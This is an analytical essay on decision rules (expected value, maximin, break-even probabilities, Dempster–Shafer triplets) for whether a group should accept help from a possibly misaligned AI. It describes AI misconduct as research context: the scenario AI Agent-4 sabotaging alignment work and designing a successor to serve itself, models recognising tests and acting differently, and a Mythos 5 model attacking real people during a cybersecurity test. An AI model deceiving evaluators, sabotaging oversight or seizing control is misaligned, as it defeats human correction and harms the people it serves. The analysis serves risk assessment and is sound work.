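# Decision rules under deep uncertainty for accepting help from a possibly misaligned AI

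## The offer, the options and what is at stake

A decision rule is a method for choosing among options when the results depend on a fact the chooser does not know. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules, which lead to different choices in some cases, including the following one. A group, most naturally a government, expects to lose to a human rival. It has access to an AI powerful enough to reverse that result, but it does not trust the AI. The AI may be *misaligned*, which here means that it would use the help it gives to take lasting control from humans. Nobody can give the group a credible probability that the AI is misaligned.

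The offer is hard to accept or refuse because the most useful help requires giving the AI power. An AI can work quickly at designing weapons, running a country's cyber defenses or directing the country's research only if people stop approving each step. Once they do, it has much of what it would need to act against them.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month account of AI development, describes a choice of this kind. In October 2027 of the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human. Safety researchers have noticed that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as though it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of its internal workings also keep registering thoughts of deception and takeover, though such probes give false alarms.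 OpenBrain's Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, the company's quick fixes fail, and Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own interests. In an alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 down and loses its lead. The scenario isn't evidence of how such a gamble would turn out, but it shows why a committee might split when the signs of danger are circumstantial and a rival is close.

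Some researchers also advocate making deals with AIs that may be misaligned. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs so that modest payments would keep even misaligned ones cooperative. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating AIs that may be working against their developers in return for help making later AIs safe.

### The base table

The group can accept the AI's help in full, refuse it, or take *limited help*, meaning only help that people can check and stop, such as advice, with no lasting powers for the AI. The numbers in the *base table* below measure how good each result is from the group's point of view.

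| | AI aligned | AI misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 100 | 0 |
| Limited help | 70 | 35 |
| Refuse | 40 | 40 |

Some arguments are easier to follow without the middle row. The *two-option menu* contains only Accept and Refuse, and the *full menu* contains all three rows.

The numbers are stipulated, not measured, so that a reader can trace any disagreement between two rules to a particular entry or assumption. The endpoints of the scale, 100 and 0, are a convention. A score of 100 means the group has beaten its rival and humans are still in control, and 0 means the AI has used its new powers to take control for good. The rival may well have lost too, but the outcome still scores 0 because no later election, revolt or treaty can undo it.

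Defeat by the rival scores 40. The group loses what it was fighting for, perhaps including its independence, but humans still run the world, and groups defeated by other humans sometimes recover. The score is the same in both columns because the AI's intentions make no difference if nobody uses it.

The 40 for defeat is probably the most disputable of the six numbers. Defeat is 60 points below victory and 40 points above loss of control, so the group has more to gain from a faithful AI than to lose from a treacherous one. The number would be closer to 100 for someone who thinks rule by an AI would be incomparably worse than any human conquest, and below 40 for someone whose rival intends a massacre.

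Limited help could include the things Redwood Research lists for a suspect AI to do under a deal, such as reporting security vulnerabilities it knows about and giving strategic advice and research ideas. Redwood concedes that an AI cannot easily make believable promises about conduct that nobody can check, but expects much of the AI's help to be verifiable. Verifiable help is weaker, however. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the committee slows down, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model speeds up AI research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people would notice it plotting.

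With a faithful AI, limited help scores 70, halfway between defeat and victory. This could represent an even chance that checked advice is enough to win. With a misaligned AI, it scores 35, slightly less than refusing. The AI holds back its best ideas and slips in some bad ones, the group loses anyway, and the people checking the advice may miss something. A one-in-eight chance of losing control, with ordinary defeat otherwise, would give exactly 35 (seven eighths of 40). These scenarios only illustrate the sizes of the scores, and others would fit the same numbers.

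"Limited" has a strict meaning here. The chief executive of the fictional company OpenBrain offers the committee a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. In the base table, this compromise would count as Accept, not Limited, because Agent-4 keeps the powers that made it dangerous.

The bottom row rests on two large assumptions. The first is that refusing means certain defeat. Real groups seldom know this, and even in *AI 2027* the committee that slows down finds itself level with its rival. The second is that refusing keeps the AI from doing harm, which would be false if the AI were already embedded in the group's systems. Agent-4, for example, is already handling OpenBrain's cybersecurity by the time anyone votes on it. The first assumption makes refusing look worse than it may be, the second makes it look better,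 and relaxing either can change what some of the rules recommend.

### What exactly is unknown

The two columns divide the possibilities by whether the AI would exploit this help to take control. The table would not work if they were divided by whether the AI has the goals its makers intended. Probably no AI has exactly those goals, and among AIs with imperfect goals, some would seize power and others would do the job faithfully. The entry for accepting help from an AI with imperfect goals would therefore have to be both 0 and 100.

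An AI with odd goals could plausibly still help faithfully. Forethought describes an AI that wants to make paperclips but for which extra money quickly loses its value. In Forethought's worked example, the AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining vast resources, or cooperate, with a 51% chance that humans keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. This AI is misaligned in both the usual sense and Forethought's, but it belongs in the left-hand column of the base table, provided the group pays. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly distinguish Agent-4 from its predecessor, Agent-3, which flatters people and is honest only where someone can check, but has no plan to take over.

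The AI's abilities matter as well as its motives. Redwood Research limits its proposal to AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. An AI that could win a great-power contest for a government may well have a higher chance than that, which is why the 0 in the top row is a real possibility.

Dividing the columns by what the AI would do with full powers also lets all three rows share the same two columns. What it would do is a fact about the AI before the group decides anything, and it stays a fact even if the group refuses and never finds out. The terms of the offer must stay fixed, though, because changing what the group gives in return can turn an AI that would rebel into one that would not, as in the paperclip example.

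### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

How the group should choose depends partly on whether it can measure the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word *risk* for uncertainty that people can measure. For example, an insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down but knows roughly how many in a thousand will. Knight used *uncertainty* for cases where nobody can collect enough similar instances to measure the odds, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The group faces uncertainty in this sense, because no statistics exist on governments that handed their defense to a suspect AI.

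In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of what he meant by "uncertain." About such things, he wrote, "We simply do not know." Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and the weather was only moderately so. He added that people still have to act under uncertainty, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation, multiplying every advantage by its probability.

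The usual textbook distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957. As Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) recount it in *Tough enough?*, a choice is under certainty when each action has one known outcome, under risk when the possible outcomes have known probabilities, and under uncertainty when those probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Many writers now call this last condition, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them credible probabilities, *deep uncertainty* or Knightian uncertainty.

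Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses *ignorance* for the worse case in which people cannot even say what kinds of harm they face. Luce and Raiffa applied the word to cases of unknown probability, but the difference is important. Someone facing ignorance in Sunstein's sense could not fill in the base table, because some of its columns would be missing. The group is assumed to know the two things that might be true of the AI and roughly what would follow from each.

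Many real cases fall between risk and deep uncertainty. Sunstein uses the term *bounded uncertainty* for cases where people know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. If the range is very narrow, the case is practically one of risk, and if it runs from 1% to 99%, it hardly helps. It is hard to say where the bounds lie for a particular AI, and specialists disagree.

Calling the choice deeply uncertain does not settle how to make it. Even Knight held that when a person faces a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person turns an opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and treats it as any other probability. Knight also thought that sensible people hardly ever see a choice as wholly isolated, except when their whole fortune or their life is at stake. The decision to accept the AI's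 help looks like such a case. On his account, the group might reasonably calculate as if it had the odds, a practice Keynes described with some irony.

### Why the table does not decide the matter

The principle that a chooser should discard dominated options requires no probabilities. An option is *dominated* if some other option is at least as good whatever the true state is, and better in at least one state. In symbols, if *w*(*c*, *s*) is the value of option *c* when the true state is *s*, then *d* dominates *c* when *w*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *w*(*c*, *s*) for every *s*, with a strict inequality for at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near consensus among researchers on this principle.

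In the base table this eliminates nothing:

- Accept beats Refuse if the AI is aligned (100 to 40) and loses if it is misaligned (0 to 40).
- Accept beats Limited help in the first case (100 to 70) and loses in the second (0 to 35).
- Limited help beats Refuse in the first case (70 to 40) and loses, narrowly, in the second (35 to 40).

Limited help comes close to dominating Refuse. If checked help from a misaligned AI did no harm, the score of 35 would rise to 40 and Limited help would dominate. Limited help does dominate the compromise of tossing a fair coin to choose between accepting and refusing. The coin toss averages 70 if the AI is aligned and 20 if it is not, while Limited help scores 70 and 35.

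Dominance also depends on which columns people include. A minister who is sure that the AI is safe has in effect deleted the right-hand column, so Accept dominates every other option. If she is sure that it is treacherous, she has in effect deleted the left-hand column, and Refuse dominates instead. Dominitz and Manski warn that people who leave out possible states will wrongly dismiss some options as dominated. Manski calls certainty without a credible basis "incredible certitude". In some arguments over whether to accept an AI's help, each side may be considering only one column.

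With both columns in place, the group needs some further rule. Dominitz and Manski hold that no single best way of choosing among undominated options exists, only more or less reasonable ones, and that decision theory does not rank the main candidates by how intelligent they are. Five approaches have a claim on the group's attention:

- To maximize *expected value*, the group settles on a probability that the AI is misaligned, weights each option's two payoffs accordingly, and takes the option with the highest average.
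- Under *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, it looks only at the worst result each option could bring and picks the option whose worst result is least bad.
- Under *minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 because he found maximin too pessimistic, it works out each option's *regret* in each column, meaning the gap between what the option yields there and what the best available option would have yielded, and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.
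- A group with *ambiguity aversion* prefers options whose probabilities it knows to options whose probabilities it does not, and so marks down an option whose value depends heavily on the unknown chance of misalignment.
- In *robust decision making*, analysts test each option against a large number of plausible futures, and the group then typically looks for one that stays good enough across the widest range of them, a standard that Mogensen and Thorstad call *robust satisficing*.

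## Why the chance of misalignment resists a single number

To maximize expected value, the group needs a probability that this particular AI is misaligned. People usually get probabilities by counting similar cases, asking experts or running tests. With a powerful AI, there are no similar cases to count, the experts disagree enormously, and the AI may recognize the tests.

### No cases to count, and experts far apart

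The result of a die roll is uncertain because the roll is random, which risk analysts call *aleatoric* uncertainty. It may also be uncertain because the person rolling doesn't know what is written on the faces, which analysts call *epistemic* uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that probability suits aleatoric uncertainty much better than epistemic uncertainty. Analysts can treat much of the uncertainty about cyber intrusions as aleatoric because intrusions happen often enough to collect statistics on. Catastrophes caused by AI have no such history, and most of the uncertainty about them is epistemic.

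Experiments can measure how often AI models behave in certain ways, but those frequencies aren't the chance of misalignment. Lohn mentions evidence that models keep up deceptive behavior 85% of the time, and a study in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Experts still don't know when an AI would begin to deceive people, or how far leaders in a real crisis would follow its advice. Similarly, years of good work under supervision show the group what its AI does with little power, but the group wants to know what it would do with a great deal.

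Expert opinion varies too much to supply a single number. In one study that Lohn cites, people concerned about AI put the probability that it causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.25, and skeptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. In another, the median estimate among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) was 0.0038.

These are also estimates of extinction by 2100, not of the chance that one given AI would betray one given user. The 0.25 covers every AI that anyone builds this century, so the chance for a single system could be far lower. It could also be higher, since a skeptic might say 0.001 because she expects governments to keep dangerous AIs away from weapons, and still think a particular AI quite likely to turn on a government that gave it weapons. An AI could also take lasting control without killing everyone, which would count as misalignment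 here but not as extinction. So the group can't use 0.001 and 0.25 as the lower and upper limits for the right-hand column of the base table.

### Tests that the AI may recognize

Testing the AI itself at least addresses the right question, but a misaligned AI that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over. A pass is therefore weak evidence of alignment, because an aligned AI would pass too. Researchers call an AI's ability to recognize tests *evaluation awareness*.

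The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AIs are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That figure doesn't show how often the model decided that it was in a test, or whether it then acted differently.

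In its November 2026 assessment of the same model, Anthropic tried to measure something closer to influence on behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioral audit, and a judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

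Anthropic gave its overall rating of the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as a single word, "low", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Two months earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The one-word rating therefore covered both how likely Anthropic thought the harm was and how unsure it was about that.

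The group could not borrow the rating even if it were a number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment pervading a model without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Its case for low overall risk also relies on safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted computing environments, that would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. A group that accepts an AI's full help removes many of these safeguards. The report also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

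Awareness of being tested may also make an AI look less safe than it is. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that its targets rely on) against real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. An AI like this might behave worse in tests than when it believes the stakes are real. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

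XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models noticing that they were being tested. The group would want to lower its estimate of the chance of misalignment a good deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

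Evaluators can try to make their tests harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell such tests from real use. If a model can't, its good behavior in tests is better evidence about its behavior elsewhere. An offer to put an AI in charge of a country's defenses would probably be harder to fake convincingly, because the AI could check the offer against the news and against what its new powers let it do.

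### Whether every choice reveals a probability

Some economists would reply that the group has a probability whether it admits it or not. Leonard Savage, who also proposed minimax regret, treated probability as a person's degree of belief, which her choices reveal. Suppose an official wants to know how likely a minister thinks it is that the AI is misaligned. He offers her a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays if the AI proves misaligned, and the other pays if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers the urn when it holds 40 red balls and prefers the bet on the AI when it holds 20, her probability lies between 20% and 40%. He can keep changing the number of red balls until she is indifferent. (The bet needs some way of settling it other than a takeover, after which the prize would not be worth much.)

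Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In a passage Sunstein quotes, he wrote that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." The economists Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley called the distinction sterile. They argued that nobody ever knows the objective probabilities, so people make all decisions under what Knight called uncertainty, and degrees of belief are a workable way to handle it.

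On this view, the group's decision implies a belief about how likely misalignment is, and declining to state a number would only hide that belief from critics. If the group weighs the base table's payoffs by their probabilities, accepting is worth 40 on average when misalignment is 60% likely, the same as refusing. A group that chooses Accept must therefore think misalignment is less than 60% likely, and one that chooses Refuse must think it is at least 60% likely.

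The philosopher Huw Price gives a more practical reason for using rough probabilities: they are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. A committee that waits for a credible number is refusing the AI's help in the meantime, and if the rival is only two months behind, that refusal may turn out to be permanent.

Sunstein replies to Savage and Friedman that Knight was writing about objective probabilities, and that having subjective probabilities doesn't mean people have the objective ones they need. An observer could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars, strangers and strange noises, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty. Similarly, someone might be asked to draw from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, winning $1,000 for a blue ball and paying $1,000 for a green one. Her willingness to draw is evidence about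 her, but not about the proportion of blue balls.

He also cites the political theorist Jon Elster, who pointed out that a researcher could get a political scientist to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Elster doubted that anyone would consider acting on that probability, and he argued that it isn't rational to act on a number just because people can always produce one.

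This seems a good answer to the claim that uncertainty does not exist. Savage's method would find a probability for the minister, but it would work equally well on a colleague with completely different beliefs. One person's 0.001 and another's 0.25 can each be consistent with that person's other beliefs, and consistency is most of what the method requires. A single person might be content with that, but a committee of ten would have ten numbers and still need a reason to act on one of them.

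Sunstein's reply is less effective against Price, whose argument rests only on the premise that the group must do something. That premise is true, but the group can choose without assigning a probability. Using maximin, for example, it can pick a row of the table by comparing the worst result in each. An observer could describe the group as if it had been sure of the worst, but the group would not have used that belief to decide. This leaves open whether the group *should* decide that way. Price's argument does rule out treating refusal as a neutral position that needs no defense.

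Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty, in which nobody can say anything about a probability, is "pretty rare", at least in regulation. Regulators can often use past frequencies, and where they can't, they can usually bound the chance of catastrophe, for example between 1% and 5%. But he suggests that even people comfortable with degrees of belief have no basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

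The group is probably in the bounded case, though the bounds may be wide. It has watched its AI work, has some test results and may have some worrying readings from inside the model. Few people with that evidence would defend a probability of one in a million or of 99.9%, but the evidence can narrow the range between those extremes only so far.

### Writing down partial ignorance

If the group knows something about the probability of misalignment but not enough to choose a single number, the simplest way to express this is a *probability interval*, the range of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. The ranges 30% to 50% and 5% to 75% have the same midpoint, 40%, but an adviser who gives the second admits to knowing much less. But the endpoints are also judgments. Someone who can't say whether the probability is 20% or 30% may also be unable to say whether the range should stop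 at 75% or 80%.

A *set of probabilities*, or credal set, is more general. Suppose one theory of how the AI learned its goals implies a 5% chance of misalignment, another implies 60%, and no theory implies anything in between. The set contains just those two numbers, whereas an interval from 5% to 60% would include many that no one believes. Sets are also useful when there are more than two columns. The group might divide misaligned AIs into those competent enough to take over and those that would try and fail, and know only that the competent kind is twice as likely as the other. A set of probabilities can include that fact, which would be lost if the group used separate intervals, from 0 to two thirds for the competent kind and from 0 to one third for the incompetent. Some decision rules work directly with intervals and sets, so the group need not pick a single number first.

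Lohn proposes a third form, the *confidence triplet*, which separates the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it. It consists of certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which must add up to 1. The triplet draws on a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. *Belief* in the catastrophe is *C*, the strength of the evidence for it. *Plausibility* is *C* + *I*, everything that the evidence against it does not rule out. Lohn calculates a probability from the evidence alone, as *C*/(*C* + *N*).

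He illustrates these with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank.

- Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face definitely has one.
- The probability of a star is 1/3, if she goes by the faces she has seen.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have stars.

The triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Even here the probability depends on a convention. Someone who thinks each hidden face is equally likely to be blank or starred would add half the ignorance to Belief and get 5/12, about 42%, instead of 33%.

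With triplets, two people can be 250-fold apart on a probability and have exactly the same evidence in favor. Lohn constructs an example from the skeptics and the concerned group in the extinction study:

| | Certainty for (*C*) | Certainty against (*N*) | Ignorance (*I*) | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

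Both groups have a Belief of 0.0005. The skeptics think they have strong evidence against extinction, so the evidence for it is a thousandth of all the evidence they have. The concerned group has almost no evidence either way, so the same 0.0005 is a quarter of its total of 0.002, which gives a probability of 0.25. If these were the real triplets, the two sides would already agree on the case for catastrophe and could focus on the case against it.

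The triplets in Lohn's example probably aren't the real ones, since the study didn't ask for them and Lohn presents the example only as mathematically possible. Related research suggests that the two groups also disagree about the positive evidence. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. But the concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, so some of the disagreement may be about how to treat ignorance.

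The group could put the same questions to its own advisers. One who answers [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one who answers [0.05, 0.15, 0.8] would both give a 25% probability of misalignment. A minister who heard only "25%" from each would not learn that the first adviser thinks she knows all she needs to know, while the second thinks most of the relevant evidence is missing.

Combining the advisers' answers is harder. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe and shows that the combined estimate depends heavily on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If the remainder is ignorance and the experts have independent evidence, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their combined Plausibility is 1. The combined Belief is higher than either expert's confidence because both have evidence for the catastrophe and neither has evidence against it.

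If the experts who say "15%" and "20%" assign the rest of their confidence to no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. Their conflict is the first expert's confidence in each outcome times the second's confidence in the opposite one, added together, or 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Their agreement is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 on no catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which makes both about 0.042. The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32.

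Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Specialists in AI risk have often read the same papers, so for them Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. He acknowledges that having several methods with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming. He also warns against reading Belief and Plausibility as the two ends of a probability interval, because combining conflicting evidence can invalidate that interpretation.

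A more basic problem is that someone still has to supply the numbers. Lohn describes Belief and Plausibility, like probability, as attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and notes that analysts have had far more practice at estimating probabilities. A minister might reasonably wonder how anyone could tell a Belief of 0.0005 from one of 0.005. The triplet is most useful for finding out which advisers are relying on evidence rather than guessing, and rough estimates are enough for that.

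### Options and states that nobody listed

All these methods start from a list of what might happen. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that uncertainty about the list itself affects any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. He is commenting on a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity has several layers of protection and catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. Grossi argues that dependence between the layers makes catastrophe more probable than it first appears, even for someone with no reason to favor one possibility over another. He then names two kinds of uncertainty that such a model leaves out, *option uncertainty*, which would concern the rows of the base table, and *state-space uncertainty*, which would concern its columns.

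The rows omit many options, such as offering the rival a treaty under which neither side uses such an AI, or asking an ally with a better-understood AI for help. "Accept" also covers many possible arrangements. Their terms can change what the AI would do, so the group can't settle on a probability of misalignment until it decides what it is offering.

It would be worse if the table were missing a column. Suppose the AI is secretly loyal to one general, or to the company that built it. It would not take control from humans, so it isn't misaligned by the definition used here. But accepting its help could end in a coup, an outcome whose value is far from the 100 in the top row. If the group had put the chance of misalignment at 20% and the chance of a faithful AI at 80%, it would have to lower one or both figures to make room for a secretly loyal AI. Its earlier evidence may not show by how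 much, because tests for an AI that seeks power for itself may not detect one that seeks power for someone else. Even a narrow probability interval holds only if the columns cover everything that could happen, and the group cannot check that they do.

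## Expected value and the break-even probability

A group with no credible estimate of the probability that an AI is misaligned can still use expected value by calculating how likely misalignment would have to be before refusing the AI's help became the better choice. If every probability the group takes seriously falls on the same side of that figure, it doesn't need to pick one to decide.

### The rule and the case for it

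If *p* is the probability that the AI is misaligned, weighting the base table's payoffs by their probabilities gives these expected values:

- Accept: 100 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 100 − 100*p*
- Limited help: 70 × (1 − *p*) + 35 × *p* = 70 − 35*p*
- Refuse: 40, whatever *p* is

The group then takes the option with the highest expected value. If misalignment is 20% likely, the expected values are 80, 63 and 40, so the group accepts the help.

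One argument for the rule is that it works well in the long run. Someone who makes the same bet repeatedly will almost certainly average close to its expected value. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, people make many important decisions only once or a few times, and it isn't clear why facts about long runs should matter to those decisions. The objection is especially strong here because if an AI took lasting control, the group would have no later bets on which to recover its losses.

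Savage's argument applies to single choices too. He listed axioms that he thought any rational person's preferences would satisfy. For example, she can rank any two options, her rankings don't run in a circle, and when she compares two options she ignores the states in which they give the same result (the sure-thing principle). Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all his axioms chooses as though she were maximizing expected value. Her choices determine a single set of probabilities, and they determine the scores she gives to outcomes except for the scale's zero point and unit. A group that chooses in any other way therefore violates at least one axiom.

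Philosophers have questioned whether reason requires the axioms and what the proof shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who chooses as if she were maximizing expected value may not hold the probabilities inferred from her choices, since other combinations of beliefs and decision rules would produce the same choices. Savage also had to assume that people have preferences about some strange options, because for every outcome there must be an option that produces it in every state. In the base table, this would include an option under which the AI takes lasting control even if it is an AI that never would.

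Even the whole argument doesn't tell the group which probability to use, since people with very different beliefs can all satisfy the axioms.

### The break-even probability

Call the value of victory *V*, the value of defeat *D* and the value of losing control *L*. On the two-option menu, accepting and refusing have the same expected value when

*V*(1 − *p*) + *Lp* = *D*

Solving for *p* gives the *break-even probability*:

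*p*\* = (*V* − *D*) / (*V* − *L*)

The numerator is what the group gains if a faithful AI turns defeat into victory, and the denominator is the difference in value between victory and loss of control. With the base table's numbers, the break-even probability is (100 − 40)/(100 − 0), or 60%, so the group should accept help if the probability that the AI is misaligned is below 60% and refuse if it is above.

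Doubling every score, or adding 500 to all of them, would leave the 60% unchanged, because it depends only on where defeat lies between victory and loss of control. If the scores are of the kind that Savage's theorem provides, a score of 40 for defeat means that the group would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a 40% chance of victory and a 60% chance of losing control. The 60% is therefore another form of that judgment. The group has to make this difficult judgment about its own values before it can use the formula to postpone the hard question about the AI.

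With all three options available, there are two break-even probabilities of misalignment. Accepting scores 30 points more than limited help if the AI is aligned and 35 fewer if it is misaligned, so the two have equal expected value at 30/(30 + 35), or about 46%. Limited help scores 30 points more than refusing if the AI is aligned and 5 fewer if it is misaligned, so those two are equal at 30/(30 + 5), or about 86%.

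| Probability of misalignment | Best option on the full menu |
|---|---|
| Below 46% | Accept |
| 46% to 86% | Limited help |
| Above 86% | Refuse |

Adding the middle option, limited help, narrows the range of probabilities over which each of the other two is best. At a 50% probability of misalignment, for example, a group with only those two options should accept, while a group with all three should take limited help. Limited help stays best up to such a high probability because, in the base table, it loses only 5 points when the AI is misaligned.

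The 60% break-even probability assumes that refusing means certain defeat. If the group would instead lose without the AI with probability *q* and otherwise win, refusing is worth 100 − 60*q*, and the break-even probability on the two-option menu falls to 60% × *q*. A group with an even chance of winning unaided should accept only if misalignment is less than 30% likely. Governments that overestimate their chance of losing will therefore take too much risk with the AI.

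### When a range is enough, and when it isn't

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of misalignment between 30% and 50%. On the two-option menu, the whole interval lies below the 60% threshold, so the group should accept, and narrowing the interval further would not change that. On the full menu, the interval rules out refusing but leaves open the choice between accepting and limited help, because the threshold between them, 46%, falls inside it. An interval from 5% to 75% would not settle the choice on either menu.

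If the group took the full range of published opinion about AI catastrophe as its probability interval, it could not make even the two-option choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' rough estimates of the probability of doom, which run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). But few people would defend the whole range, so the group could reasonably discard the extremes. With the base table's numbers, it might then be able to choose.

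The break-even probability depends heavily on the score for losing control. Someone who thinks a permanent AI takeover would be far worse than any human conquest might score it at −1,000 instead of 0. The break-even probability is then 60/1,100, or about 5.5%.

The two estimates of extinction risk from the previous section, 0.001 from skeptics and 0.25 from people concerned about AI, illustrate the effect, though they aren't estimates for this AI. With the original table, a minister using either figure would accept, since the expected values are 99.9 and 75 against 40 for refusing, so the 250-fold disagreement doesn't change the decision. With loss of control at −1,000, accepting is worth 98.9 to a minister who uses 0.001 and −175 to one who uses 0.25, so the first accepts and the second refuses. They would disagree for any loss-of-control score between −140 and −59,900.

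The rule doesn't limit how low the score can go. If losing control is scored as infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero and the group should refuse help however small the risk. The probabilities then no longer affect the decision, which is a reason to be suspicious of infinite scores.

On the full menu, the best choice also depends on what the 35 for limited help represents, so two groups that agree on all six numbers in the base table could still choose differently. If the 35 represents a one-in-eight chance of losing control, with ordinary defeat otherwise, then rescoring loss of control at −1,000 lowers it to −90. Accepting is then best when the probability of misalignment is below about 3%, limited help is best from there to about 19%, and refusing is best above that. If the 35 represents bad advice with no chance of a takeover, it stays at 35, and limited help remains best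 up to 86%.

A narrower range helps only if the break-even point lies outside it. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported on a survey of 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far smaller spread than among human experts. Taken as a range for the chance of misalignment, this would comfortably favor accepting with the original table, but it straddles 5.5%. (It would be a strange thing to rely on, since the models were estimating a different risk and a misaligned AI might prefer people to think the risk was low.)

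*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the choice depends on how bad losing control would be, but its model includes a rival. Two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be larger than 1.

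In a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states, with the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that a state whose rival pauses does better to pause too once *C* exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, *C* has to exceed about 8.9, because pausing then cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. The risk falls so little because the rival will probably win with a dangerous AI of its own.

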